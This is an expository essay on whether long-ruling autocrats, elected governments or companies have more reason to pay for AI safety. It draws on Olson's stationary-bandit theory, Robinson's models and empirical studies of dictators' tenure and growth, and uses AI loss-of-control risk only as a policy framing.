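# Time horizons and AI safety spending: long-ruling autocrats, elected governments and companies compared

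## What is being compared, and why might time horizons matter for AI safety?

A time horizon is how far ahead an actor looks when weighing costs and benefits. Political economists use the idea to explain why some governments and companies spend money early to prevent problems while others wait until the problems occur. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a hard case for all of them. Many researchers think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe within the next decade or two, but taking precautions means spending money and moving more slowly now. If a precaution works, whoever paid for it has little to show for the money because the harm never happens.

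One argument is that the actor who discounts the future least should spend the most on AI safety. A ruler who expects thirty more years in power will probably still be there when the harm comes, and so has a reason to pay for safety now. A president two years from an election, or a chief executive six weeks from an earnings report, seems to lack that reason.

Not everyone accepts this picture of the far-sighted autocrat. Millemaci and Monteforte (2025) studied more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2019 in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term*, and their short answer to the title's question is "probably not". *Liberalism Forever* (2026) approaches the issue from the democratic side, arguing that people worried about the far future have underrated an ordinary tool, free markets with democratic governments correcting market failures.

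### The actors

In government, an autocrat with secure tenure leaves office by dying, or through a coup or revolt that seldom comes on a known date. An elected leader knows when the next election is, and a term limit often fixes the last possible day in office. Voters have no office to lose, and their interest in the future lasts until they die. A thirty-year-old voter may therefore have reason to look further ahead than either kind of leader, though a single vote has very little effect on policy.

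A company's board can remove a salaried chief executive, and much of the executive's pay usually depends on the share price. A controlling founder is harder to remove, often because dual-class shares give founders or other insiders more votes than their economic stake would carry. Shareholders can sell within seconds, but even those who own shares briefly have some reason to care about distant losses, because the price they get depends on what buyers expect the company to earn later.

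### The harm

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and nobody can stop or correct them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, name three conditions that are all needed for this to happen: systems able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. People choose the deployment. A company can limit what a system may access, or keep it out of power grids and banks, but it then gives up some of what the system could earn. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that the necessary capabilities will never appear or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

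They also disagree about what counts. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared definitions from governments, researchers and AI companies and found no settled one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves room for recovery, for instance, while several other definitions require that there be no clear way back. Their own proposal is a scale:

- "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain
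- "bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost
- "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as harm can be, as in human extinction

The distinction between bounded and strict matters when comparing rulers and executives, because a well-protected autocrat might survive a bounded disaster with power intact, but nobody would survive extinction.

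*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds a slower route, in which people passively cede control to AI systems without any system trying to take it. Such a loss may have no date, which makes it hard to fit into any theory about how far ahead leaders look.

### What counts as paying

AI safety spending is money, computing power, staff or accepted delay devoted to preventing severe harm from AI, including loss of control.

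The most useful benchmark for spending is a recommendation from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), which finds that spending at least 1% of GDP every year is worthwhile under most of the assumptions tried. Jones puts US GDP at about $85,000 per person, so 1% is about $850 per person each year. As a precedent for spending on this scale, Jones cites the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost activity while facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

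Computing power is easier to observe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate is self-reported and covers a single week. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that Anthropic's rival OpenAI puts the overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20%. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show which company devotes more computing power to safety.

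Time is the third thing a company or government can give up for safety. In November 2026 Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei said that no particular incident lay behind the decision. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which doesn't fit the idea that investors always punish caution. But the company had been on the stock market for only eleven days, and one day's trading is weak evidence of how patient investors are.

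An actor can sometimes choose whether to give up money or speed for the sake of safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides a fixed stock of computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Extra computing power for safety has to come from one of the other two uses. Taking it from capability research delays new abilities, while taking it from customers gives them worse service but causes no delay. In the model's baseline, taking it from customers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger was smaller. Those numbers depend heavily on assumptions about how well safety research works. If the model's structure is right, though, a company that fears falling behind can still do more safety research without slowing down, so that fear doesn't fully excuse a failure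 to do it.

### Discounting

Economists express patience as a discount factor, which is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an actor gives to a gain or loss one year from now compared with the same one today. Jones uses 0.99. With that factor, a loss of 100 ten years away counts as 0.99¹⁰ × 100, or about 90, in a decision made today.

Here, the 0.99 represents only impatience, the preference for having good things sooner. Someone in office has another reason to discount the loss, because they may have left by the time it occurs. The exit hazard is the probability that a leader or executive still in office leaves within the next year, for any reason. If it is 10% and the leader cares about the loss only while in office, the yearly weight falls to 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891, and the loss of 100 counts for about 32.

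Death must be treated separately from leaving office, because a president who loses an election can still die in the catastrophe. For losses a person can still suffer after leaving office, such as losing their life or savings, the relevant hazard is the chance of dying first. At 2% a year, the loss of 100 counts for about 74. The exit hazard already includes death in office, so multiplying by both would count it twice. The same president could therefore put a weight of 32 on a collapse in tax revenue and 74 on a threat to their own life.

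Secure tenure lowers only the exit hazard, the chance of losing office in a given year. A ruler who purges every rival may still be impulsive or elderly. The relevant measure is expected remaining tenure, the time a leader can still expect to hold office, rather than years already served. With a constant exit hazard of 10% a year, this is about ten years, whether the leader took office last spring or three decades ago.

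Jones also shows how such a weight turns into spending. In the model, a person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, which strikes at the end of a period of ten years in the baseline. The best division satisfies a short formula:

spending ÷ consumption = (how strongly the risk responds to spending) × (size of the risk) × (discounted value of remaining life, in years of consumption)

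Jones first fills in the formula with cautious round numbers. He assumes that the risk is 1% and that a 1% increase in spending reduces it by 0.01%, a responsiveness of 0.01. The usual American figure for the value of a life, $10 million, is about 180 times yearly consumption per person. Multiplying these gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or roughly 1.8% of GDP. The fuller calculation, with less cautious assumptions about what spending can achieve, gives 15.8%.

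Discounting affects the ratio of spending to consumption through the last factor. If the weight on the future is halved and everything else stays fixed, the ratio halves. This is the strictest form of the claim about patient actors, and it is correct under that condition.

The other two factors can still outweigh the time horizon. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and in 33.1% of them the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Even a perfectly patient ruler should spend nothing on a precaution that doesn't work, so a ruler who spends nothing may be short-sighted or may think the available precautions are useless.

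None of these calculations gives any weight to people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley's *Longtermism's Limited Role* reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, arguing that the cost-benefit analysis governments already use implies much more spending to prevent catastrophes, including AI disasters. The horizon that matters is therefore a few decades, well within the life of a middle-aged voter, so people have a reason to pay for AI safety even if they don't care about the distant future.

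### Horizon, stake and action

It is easy to confuse how far ahead an actor looks with how much of the loss that actor bears. In an extinction, an autocrat and a voter each lose one life, but the autocrat also loses power and a claim on the country's income. The economist Mancur Olson used this larger stake to explain why settled rulers provide public goods. By contrast, a company that delays a model by six weeks bears most of the cost, while almost all of the benefit goes to people who own no shares in it. Jones calls these outside effects huge and thinks it almost certain that AI companies left to themselves will produce an inefficient result. A founder with total control and a fifty-year horizon would face the same problem, because looking further ahead at their own losses would not make them count other people's.

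An actor can also look far ahead, stand to lose a great deal, and still do nothing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes two failures that people often confuse. Corporate indifference means a company accepts a known risk because profits are at stake. Coordination failure can stop everyone from acting even when they all agree about the danger.

Competition is the obvious reason for the second kind of failure. Industry insiders interviewed for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) said that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down but rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*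 describes how the company tracks its use of computing power and notes that the figures would probably change if developers coordinated on pace. If so, the share of computing power that goes to safety depends on what rivals do as well as on how patient Anthropic's managers are.

This makes the evidence harder to interpret than the simple claim suggests. Millemaci and Monteforte infer governments' priorities from their countries' outcomes. A country could score badly because its leader was impatient, because the losses fell on people the leader could ignore, or because its ministries were incompetent, and a good score is ambiguous in the same way.

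Predictions about AI under autocratic leadership often focus on what would be done about safety and ignore leaders' time horizons. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, an October 2025 forum essay about the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), predicts that a Chinese lead in AI would mean less effort to prevent an AI takeover. It argues that fewer people in China deeply understand the risk, and that a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both countries racing. It concedes that state control might reduce racing between developers inside China, but expects this effect to be fairly weak. The essay doesn't consider how long China's leaders expect to stay in office.

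## Why would a secure autocrat pay for the future?

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) starts with a villager in southern Italy who favoured monarchy because a king owns the country as someone owns a house, and "when the wiring is wrong, he fixes it". Olson preferred democracy but couldn't deny that an owner has this incentive, and built a theory to find out how far that incentive extends.

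### From bandit to king

Olson's theory begins with a large society that has no government. Roving bandits take whatever they find, because anything they leave will go to the next gang. People then have little reason to produce, so there is soon little to steal. Everyone would gain from peace, but in a population of a million, a person who works for it bears the whole burden and gets about a millionth of the benefit. Olson concludes that no large society ever established order by agreement among its members.

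Order comes from a bandit strong enough to seize a territory and keep other thieves out. Olson based this "stationary bandit" on Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed people heavily, but he used his army to suppress bandits and defeated a large roving force led by a man known as White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits, even though he stole from them continuously.

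A bandit who stays has to live with the results of his theft. If he takes everything this year, nobody will plant next year. He does better by taking a regular share and leaving the rest, so people have a reason to work and save. He also stops others from robbing or killing his subjects, because they pay him taxes.

The same motive leads him to provide public goods such as flood defences and public order, which benefit everyone in a territory whether or not they helped to pay. When a public good raises incomes, the ruler collects part of the increase as tax. Olson calls this stake in the income of the whole society an encompassing interest. He thinks the ruler is more like a rancher, who waters and protects his cattle, than a wolf.

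But the autocrat, like the rancher, also wants to take as much as possible. Raising taxes from a low level increases revenue, until people work and invest so much less that revenue falls. A self-interested autocrat sets the rate that brings in the most revenue, collects far more than the public goods cost, and keeps the difference. Olson thinks most of it goes on armies, prestige and conquest, which cost far more than palaces. He disagrees with the villager here because a king is like someone who owns every house in the country and the labour of everyone in them, and who charges a monopolist's rent for all of it.

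### How much the ruler spends

Suppose the autocrat receives one third of any increase in national income. The autocrat then recovers a dollar spent on public goods only if it raises national income by at least $3. A project that returns $2.50 to the country for each dollar spent brings the ruler about 83 cents, so the ruler won't fund it, even though the country would gain $1.50 after costs. In general, a ruler stops spending when the last dollar raises national income by $1 divided by the ruler's share.

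A ruling majority has a larger share of national income because its members also earn a living in the market. In Olson's example, they earn three fifths of national income and transfer another fifth to themselves, for a total of four fifths. The reciprocal of that share is five fourths, so the majority stops taking from everyone else when the last dollar taken costs the country $1.25. An autocrat with a one-third share continues until the cost reaches $3. Olson calculated the $1.25 figure for redistribution, but the same arithmetic applies to public goods, so the majority keeps funding projects until the return on the last dollar falls to $1.25.

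A narrow group can behave much worse than an autocrat. A typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, so it has reason to pursue a favour until society loses at least a hundred times what the lobby's members gain. Olson therefore doesn't claim that every democracy serves the general interest better than every dictatorship.

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned the argument into a formal model. McGuire (2001), in *Failures in Governance*, restates its condition for spending on public goods:

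S × r(t) × Y′(G) = 1

- G is spending on public goods.
- Y(G) is what the economy would produce with that spending if taxes discouraged nobody, and Y′(G) is the extra output from one more unit of G.
- t is the tax rate, between 0 and 1.
- r(t) is the fraction of Y(G) that people still produce at that tax rate.
- F is the fraction of market income that the rulers earn themselves.
- S is the rulers' total share of actual output, equal to F + (1 − F)t.

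The left side is what the rulers gain from one more unit of public goods, and the right side is what the unit costs. Dividing both sides by S gives r(t) × Y′(G) = 1/S, which is the reciprocal rule. A pure autocrat earns nothing in the market, so F is 0 and S is the tax rate.

Suppose, for example, that r(t) = (1 − t)². Revenue as a fraction of potential output is then t(1 − t)², which is 12.8% at a tax rate of 20%, peaks at about 14.8% at a rate of one third, and falls to 12.5% at a rate of one half. The autocrat chooses a rate of one third and then spends on public goods until the last unit spent adds three units of output.

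Spending can differ by more than the ratio of 3 to 1.25. If output rises with the square root of G and r is the same in both cases, the best level of G for the rulers is proportional to the square of their share. Rulers with a four-fifths share then spend (0.8 ÷ 0.333)², or almost six times, as much as an autocrat with one third. McGuire and Olson prove that a majority earning a large enough part of market income would redistribute nothing to itself and provide the ideal level of public goods.

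A narrower stake doesn't always mean less spending. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, shows that heavy taxation can shrink the tax base so much that an autocrat spends more on public works to make up part of the loss. McGuire acknowledges that this later model has no explicit time dimension and that its autocrat stays in power indefinitely without spending anything to do so.

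We can add time to the reciprocal rule by multiplying the ruler's share by the weight the ruler gives to the date when the benefit arrives. Suppose a public good pays off in ten years and the annual discount factor is 0.99. If an autocrat with a one-third share has a 2% chance of losing office each year, the weight is about 0.74 and the autocrat will require a return of about 4. If the chance is 10%, the weight falls to about 0.32 and the required return rises to about 9.5. But a ruling group with a four-fifths share and the same 10% chance would also require only about 4, so in this example a broad stake makes up for insecure office.

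### When the ruler may not last

Olson's argument about time horizons is verbal. An autocrat who cares only about getting through the next year gains more by seizing a mill worth 100 than by leaving it alone and collecting 5 a year in tax. One who expects to rule for thirty more years would collect 150 from the same mill (ignoring discounting) and so has reason to protect it. The short-sighted ruler also gains by repudiating debts, printing money and ceasing to enforce long-term contracts. In the extreme case, a ruler with no reason to care about future output has the incentives of a roving bandit and becomes one.

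War can also shorten the time horizon of a ruler who is in no danger of losing power altogether. Olson notes that a ruler who may soon lose a border province has a short time horizon for that province.

A patient autocrat also needs subjects to believe in that patience. An autocrat can promise never to confiscate property, but by definition no judge can enforce the promise. People know that even a restrained ruler may become insecure or lack an heir, so they invest less.

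Dynasties partly remedy this, because a king who values his heir's reign has a horizon that extends beyond his own death. Olson sees this as one reason subjects could sincerely wish the king a long life, and why so many societies accepted hereditary rule even though the king's son was almost never the most talented candidate.

Succession remains the weak point. Only an independent body able to choose the next ruler and impose its choice could guarantee an orderly handover. A body that powerful could also remove the present ruler, so an absolute ruler cannot allow it to exist. Agreeing on an heir reduces the uncertainty, but nobody can enforce the agreement. Olson predicts that autocracies will rarely perform well for more than a generation, and he finds no historical example of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who all respected their subjects' property and contracts.

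He concedes that elected leaders may have even shorter time horizons than the typical autocrat, and that democracies lose a good deal of efficiency because of it. But he argues that the courts and legal rights of a secure democracy outlast its leaders. People in such countries set up trusts for their great-grandchildren, which would make little sense if they expected their rights to disappear at the next election. Capital also tends to flow from unstable dictatorships to stable democracies, even though it earns only modest returns there.

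This answer works well for economic growth, which depends heavily on private investment, but less well for disaster prevention. A court that protects a factory owner's title gives the owner confidence to invest, but people in office still have to decide to fund research that benefits everybody.

### The country as private capital

The economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe goes well beyond Olson. In an essay published by the Mises Institute, he compares a king to the private owner of a government and an elected leader to its temporary caretaker. The caretaker can use the government's resources while in office but doesn't own their capital value, so the loss from running them down falls on a successor. An owner would bear that loss personally. Hoppe deduces that a private owner of government will tend to plan further ahead and exploit the population less. He adds that heavy exploitation makes the population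 more concerned with the present too, so caretaker government would shorten everyone's horizon.

Olson agrees that a secure dynasty is better than an insecure one, but not that it is better than democracy, because even a king with an infinite horizon would tax at the revenue-maximising rate. *A Critique of Hans-Hermann Hoppe's Thesis on Lesser Harmfulness of Monarchy* makes a similar objection within Hoppe's own framework, arguing that a monarch's greater patience isn't enough to show that monarchy violates property rights less than democracy does.

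Slenzok, of the University of Zielona Góra, argues that Hoppe treats monarchs as a kind of capitalist landowner and so overlooks the political incentives they face, which can push them away from free markets. This seems right, and it applies to Olson's rancher as well. A king who builds roads and schools has to worry that the people who use them will overthrow him, while a landowner who drains a field faces no such risk from the field.

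### Public works that threaten the ruler

Robinson (2001), in *When is a State Predatory?*, builds a model around that worry. An elite decides how much to invest in infrastructure, which raises output but also makes it easier for its opponents to organise and take over. The elite invests until:

its share of the extra output = the cost + (discount factor) × (added chance of losing power) × (value of being in power − value of being out of it)

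This is Olson's rule with the last term added. That term means patience can make things worse, because an elite that cares more about the future also cares more about still being in power then.

Suppose that being in power is worth 10 a year more than being out of it, and that power changes hands with a probability of 5% a year. In Robinson's model, a group that loses power can later win it back. An impatient elite with a discount factor of 0.9 then values being in power at about 53, and a patient elite with a discount factor of 0.99 values it at about 92. If a new road adds one percentage point to the chance of losing power, the expected political loss is about 0.47 for the impatient elite and 0.91 for the patient one, so the patient elite is more likely to leave the road unbuilt.

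This result depends partly on how Robinson set up the basic model. The road provides its benefit in the same period in which the elite builds it, so patience increases the political downside without increasing the benefit. Robinson sketches a second version in which public capital carries over to the next period. Patience then also raises the value of the road, and Robinson treats which effect is larger as an empirical question.

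When the benefits of power are too small for anyone else to want to seize it, a larger stake makes the elite invest more, as Olson said. When the benefits are greater, a larger stake also gives the elite more to lose, and it may invest less. Robinson expects the worst policies in countries with plentiful natural resources, little education and an unstable political system.

The opposition could promise not to take power if the elite builds the road, or to compensate the elite if it does take power, but nobody could enforce that promise afterwards. *Theories of "Bad Policy"* (Robinson, 1998) lists the inability to settle such conflicts with transfers as one of the general causes of bad policy in every type of regime.

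Robinson's 2001 paper describes three long-lasting dictatorships. Rafael Trujillo, who ruled the Dominican Republic from 1930 to 1961, came to control about 85% of the economy, close to the largest encompassing interest possible, yet he avoided building roads that would have connected villages to the modern economy. The Somoza family ruled Nicaragua for more than forty years and owned about a third of its economy, but income per person grew by only 0.8% a year, the slowest rate in Latin America at the time. Under Mobutu Sese Seko, dictator of Zaire from 1965 to 1997, the road network shrank to 6,000 miles, from about 90,000 at independence. In a passage reproduced by Econlib (2014), Acemoglu and Robinson ask why Mobutu didn't enrich the Congolese and then take more from them. They answer that the institutions that bring growth can also move income and power away from a dictator.

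The fear is older than modern dictatorship. Tsar Nicholas I and the Austrian chancellor Metternich each allowed only one railway, while Britain, Germany and the United States were building them quickly. By 1850 Russia had 501 km of track, compared with 9,797 km in Britain.

However, Robinson finds no sign that the leaders behind fast growth in South Korea and Taiwan had large personal holdings or planned dynasties. Singapore may be an exception on dynasties. Lee Kuan Yew's son became its prime minister in 2004.

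These cases are evidence that a long reign and a huge stake are not enough to produce good policy. They are weaker evidence about patience, which depends on how long a ruler expects to last. Robinson admits that the Somozas or the Duvaliers of Haiti could have feared overthrow every year and simply been lucky, but he judges from the historical record that both families felt secure for long periods. A handful of notorious dictators is also a selected sample, so statistical tests of tenure such as Millemaci and Monteforte's are needed.

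Security and patience can have quite different effects. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) use "political replacement effect" for a ruling elite's fear that innovation will erode its advantages and lead to its replacement. They find that elites seldom block development when political competition is strong or when they are highly entrenched. In their account, elites do so only when competition is limited and their power is threatened, and more readily when the stakes of holding power are high.

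That partly supports the idea that a secure autocrat would pay for the future, since he can let the country change with less fear of losing power. Robinson's cases are harder to explain this way, because the Somozas and Duvaliers looked secure and still held their countries back. They may have been secure partly because they had not built roads. A ruler would then partly choose his own exit hazard, and a long expected tenure could be the result of neglecting the country.

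Investment can also make a ruler safer. Robinson notes that earlier work by Grossman and Noh assumed that better policies lead to longer survival. If growth gives a regime money to win over potential opponents, investment and security can reinforce each other. A ruler of a very poor and unstable country expects to fall soon whatever happens and may as well plunder it, which makes the fall more likely. A ruler who starts from a stronger position invests, becomes safer, and so has more reason to invest again. Such a ruler might even invest more than the population would want, because growth also helps the ruler stay in office. Two equally patient rulers could then behave in opposite ways because one started with a stronger economy.

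*A Theory of Developmental Dictatorship* (Park 2024) challenges Olson most directly. Park's dictator decides each period how much revenue to keep and how much to invest. Investment creates skilled jobs, parents pay for education so their children can get them, and educated citizens are more likely to want democracy and to join a movement for it. The dictator does best by investing heavily while the country is poor and the middle class small, then investing little or nothing once the middle class becomes a threat. A dictator who looks further ahead slows growth to stay in power longer, and the economy settles at a lower level of development. If the middle class were no threat and investment earned good returns, the same dictator would let the economy keep growing.

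Park's example is the South Korean dictator Park Chung-hee, whose government was highly efficient in its early years and performed worse after 1972, when constitutional changes secured his long-term rule. Olson's theory would predict the opposite. But this is only one case, and the oil shocks of the 1970s hurt governments of every kind.

### When the public good is preventing a catastrophe

All these models concern public goods that raise income. A precaution against catastrophe instead protects what already exists, which for an autocrat includes the regime itself.

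An autocrat may fund a precaution that their tax share alone would not justify if the disaster could also end their rule. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and lowers the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The disaster would cost the country 1,500 in income, so the precaution is worth 1.5 to the country on average. An autocrat with a one-third tax share gains only 0.5 and, by the reciprocal rule, refuses to pay. Now suppose the disaster would also bring down the regime, and the autocrat values staying in power at 900, apart from the lost taxes. The precaution is then worth 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 to the autocrat, who pays for it.

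Expected tenure still matters. If the disaster is ten years away, the 1.4 shrinks to about 1.03 for an autocrat with an exit hazard of 2% a year and to about 0.44 for one with a hazard of 10%, so only the secure autocrat still has reason to pay, and only just. This is the strongest theoretical case for the patient autocrat, but it depends on the disaster threatening the regime. If the ruler could survive it and keep power, only the tax share would count.

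Robinson's objection also applies here. If the precaution raises the chance of an overthrow by 0.1 percentage points, the autocrat loses 0.9, which cancels the whole benefit to the regime. Precautions differ a lot in how much they raise that chance. Research on how to control AI systems does very little to help a ruler's opponents. An independent inspectorate with the power to shut down the ruler's own AI projects is riskier for the ruler, because it is the kind of separate authority that Olson thinks an absolute ruler cannot allow. So a secure autocrat might willingly fund research laboratories but still refuse to accept independent inspectors.

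Many of the people who benefit from preventing an AI catastrophe live abroad. McGuire's 2001 paper models a government that represents one region and rules another whose people have no say. The government provides public goods in the excluded region only up to the point where the extra taxes it collects there repay the cost. Foreigners pay it no taxes, so a self-interested government has no such reason to protect them. If an autocrat takes a third of the income of a country that produces a fifth of world output, the autocrat gets one fifteenth of the world's gain. Counting income alone, the autocrat stops paying when the last dollar spent is worth $15 to the world. A majority that receives four fifths of the same country's income stops at $6.25, which is better but still well above the ideal of $1.

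Safety spending that protects a ruler can also benefit foreigners without reducing the ruler's own protection. But the ruler then has a reason to wait, because another government might pay first. Olson began with this collective action problem, and he thought small groups could often solve it. In a hunting band of fifty or a hundred people, each family gets a noticeable part of the benefit and can make clear that it will cooperate only if the others do. The few states able to build the most advanced AI are more like such a band than a population of millions, although racing between them could prevent cooperation. They would also need to check that the others were keeping the agreement, which is harder with a secret computing project than with a neighbour's work.

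## Do autocrats who rule longer invest more?

Researchers who test Olson's theory cannot observe how long a ruler expects to stay in power, so many have used the years already served, which are a poor substitute. In *The Dictator Effect*, Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012) recorded years in office for the rulers of 58 countries in Africa and the Near East from 1960 to 2009. About 11% of rulers lost power each year, and this rate seemed to stay much the same however long they had ruled. If so, the years rulers have served do not indicate how much longer they can expect to stay.

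However, the average risk of leaving office can stay flat because two effects offset each other. The longer rulers serve, the larger the share of those remaining who are hard to remove, which lowers the risk, while old age and illness raise it.

Performance also affects tenure. If growth helps rulers survive, long tenure will be correlated with fast growth even if long tenure doesn't cause growth. Dictators who stayed in power by neglecting their countries, as some of those Robinson discusses may have done, would bias the comparison the other way.

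In *Autocratic time horizons and the growth effect of foreign direct investment*, Bak and Moon (2019) try to approximate expected tenure more closely by estimating each leader's chance of losing office in a given year. They base the estimate on signs that outsiders can observe, including wars, coup attempts, strikes, riots, the fate of previous leaders and the leader's own tenure. This exit hazard averages about 10% in their sample of autocracies, and half of the observations lie between 4% and 14%. Unlike a count of past changes of government, it can rise and fall while the same leader is in power. But Bak and Moon acknowledge that their method assumes dictators judge their prospects by the same signs as political scientists do. A dictator may also know things that the data don't include, such as a plot or a medical diagnosis.

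### Secure rulers

In an early test, Clague, Keefer, Knack and Olson (1996) found that autocrats with longer tenure protected property and contracts better. One of their indicators was "contract-intensive money", the share of a country's money that people keep in banks instead of as cash. People leave more money in banks when they trust contracts.

Bak and Moon repeated this test in 78 countries, using their estimated exit hazard in place of years served. They also found that secure rulers protect property better, but only slightly. In one version, raising the hazard from 4% to 14% lowers the share of money in banks by about 0.6 percentage points. In another, which lets the share adjust slowly, the drop is 0.3 points in the first year and about 1.4 points in the long run.

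Their main test concerns foreign investment in 64 autocracies between 1970 and 2005. Foreign firms bring technology and skills, but the host country benefits only if those firms share what they know and local firms spend money copying it. Both groups of firms have more reason to do so if they don't expect the ruler to seize the results. In the preferred estimate, an extra 1% of GDP in foreign investment went with 0.54 percentage points more growth when the exit hazard was 4%, and with 0.44 points less when it was 14%. At the average hazard of 10%, foreign investment had no clear effect.

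Simpler regressions on the same data give effects of about 0.2 points in each direction, less than half the size of those from the more elaborate method. That method uses past values of the variables to limit reverse causation. Four of its five versions used too many past values for the standard check on their validity to work, so Bak and Moon rely on the remaining one. All the regressions show the same pattern, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

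The evidence that secure rulers help mainly by protecting property is mixed. Foreign investment did more for growth in autocracies with stronger property rights, which fits the theory. But when Bak and Moon put the exit hazard and property rights into the same regression, only the exit hazard still had an influence. If the theory were right, the opposite should have happened. Either money in banks is a bad measure of property rights, or secure rulers help in some other way.

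Foreign aid offers another test, because governments receive most of it and decide how to use it. Wright (2008), in *To Invest or Insure?*, examined dictatorships in 71 developing countries from 1961 to 2001. Aid was associated with economic growth when the dictator had a long time horizon and with economic decline when the horizon was short. Wright argues that insecure dictators spend the money on repression and buying off opponents, and save some as personal insurance against losing power.

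Only half of this result has held up. Kilby and Kline reran Wright's regressions in their comment *To Invest or Insure?* and found that the benefit of aid under secure dictators depended on two observations from Jordan. Without them, aid had no effect under secure dictators but still did harm under insecure ones. So the aid data are much stronger evidence for Olson's claim that an insecure ruler behaves like a roving bandit than for his claim that a secure one builds for the future.

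Private investment under a long-ruling dictator is also hard to interpret, because investors may trust the dictator or may just be more worried about whoever comes next. *No Better Time Than Now. Future Uncertainty and Private Investment Under Dictatorship* models the second possibility. In the model, economic elites don't know which authoritarian successor will take over or whether that successor's promises are honest. This uncertainty can give them a reason to invest now, even under a ruler whom no institution constrains.

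### Long-serving rulers

Papaioannou and van Zanden's main finding is that economic growth slows the longer a ruler stays in office. Each year in office lowered annual growth in income per person by about 0.13 percentage points. After twenty years, the loss was about 2.6 points a year, compared with average growth of under 1.6% in the sample. The estimate barely changed when they allowed for how democratic each country was. It fell to 0.09 points when they added Latin America, and the effect was a little smaller after 1991 than before.

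Inflation also rose the longer a ruler stayed in office, and political institutions became less democratic. Over twenty to twenty-five years under the same ruler, a country's score fell by about one point on a democracy scale from −10 to 10.

The paper illustrates the typical course of a long reign with Félix Houphouët-Boigny in Ivory Coast, Mobutu in Zaire, Muammar Gaddafi in Libya and Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe. Income per person in all four countries held up or rose at first, then fell steeply. Four selected cases are weak evidence on their own, but they match the pattern in the regressions.

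It is harder to say how much long rule contributed to the decline. The method guards against reverse causation for investment, trade, schooling and inflation, but it assumes that the economy doesn't affect how long rulers stay in office. The estimate therefore understates the harm from long rule if growth keeps rulers in power, and overstates it if rulers survive by holding their countries back.

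The decline is not universal either. Papaioannou and van Zanden found no effect on growth in oil-producing countries, where rulers can live off the oil even if the rest of the economy does badly, and where oil prices may hide the results of bad policy. They also found none in countries with a long history of statehood, where older institutions may restrain the ruler.

*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) finds a different pattern worldwide. Some of its regressions on income and regime type, which cover 140 to 164 countries, include leader tenure. Each extra year in office went with slightly higher growth, by 0.01 to 0.03 percentage points. Over twenty years that would add up to 0.3 to 0.5 points, but in six of seven versions the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Long tenure therefore looks damaging in the young states of Africa and the Near East, but not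 clearly good or bad worldwide.

Growth during a leader's time in office is a poor measure of what that leader contributed, as Easterly and Pennings (2020) found when they tried to estimate individual leaders' contributions. Leaders do affect growth on average, at least in autocracies. Jones and Olken (2005) found that growth changed after autocrats died in office, but not after democratic leaders did.

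Annual growth in Papaioannou and van Zanden's sample has a standard deviation of 9.65 percentage points. Even if growth in each year of a leader's ten years in office were independent, the ten-year average would have a standard error of about 3 points, roughly twice the sample's average growth rate. A dictator who presided over 5% growth may therefore have been far-sighted, or may have benefited from luck, such as a favorable copper price.

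### What the ruler gets to hear

Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012) offer two explanations for the decline. The first, from Olson, is that a dictator's time horizon shrinks as he gets older, and he starts to plunder what he used to protect. The second is that he no longer knows what is going on.

The economist Ronald Wintrobe called the underlying problem the dictator's dilemma. A dictator can punish anyone, so people around him hide both bad news and disloyalty. A minister whose policy has failed, for example, has a reason to report that it worked. The dictator knows that people flatter him, so he also stops believing true reports. Many dictators begin as the leader of a team that staged a coup or won a disputed election. As their distrust grows, they remove the team's independent members and rely on relatives and others who seem loyal. These people are even less likely to correct them. Papaioannou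 and van Zanden call the result a "disinformation trap".

The journal version, *The dictator effect* (2014), emphasises the role of information and adds a "winner effect", meaning that power changes a dictator's personality. Neither explanation requires a short time horizon. A ruler who expects thirty more years in office will still not repair a dam if every engineer tells him it is sound. A leader's favourite AI project would have the same problem, since its engineers would have good reason not to report that they were struggling to control the AI.

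The regressions don't show that this is the mechanism, because none of the variables measures what rulers were told or believed. They show only that results got worse with time, which would also happen if rulers' time horizons shrank.

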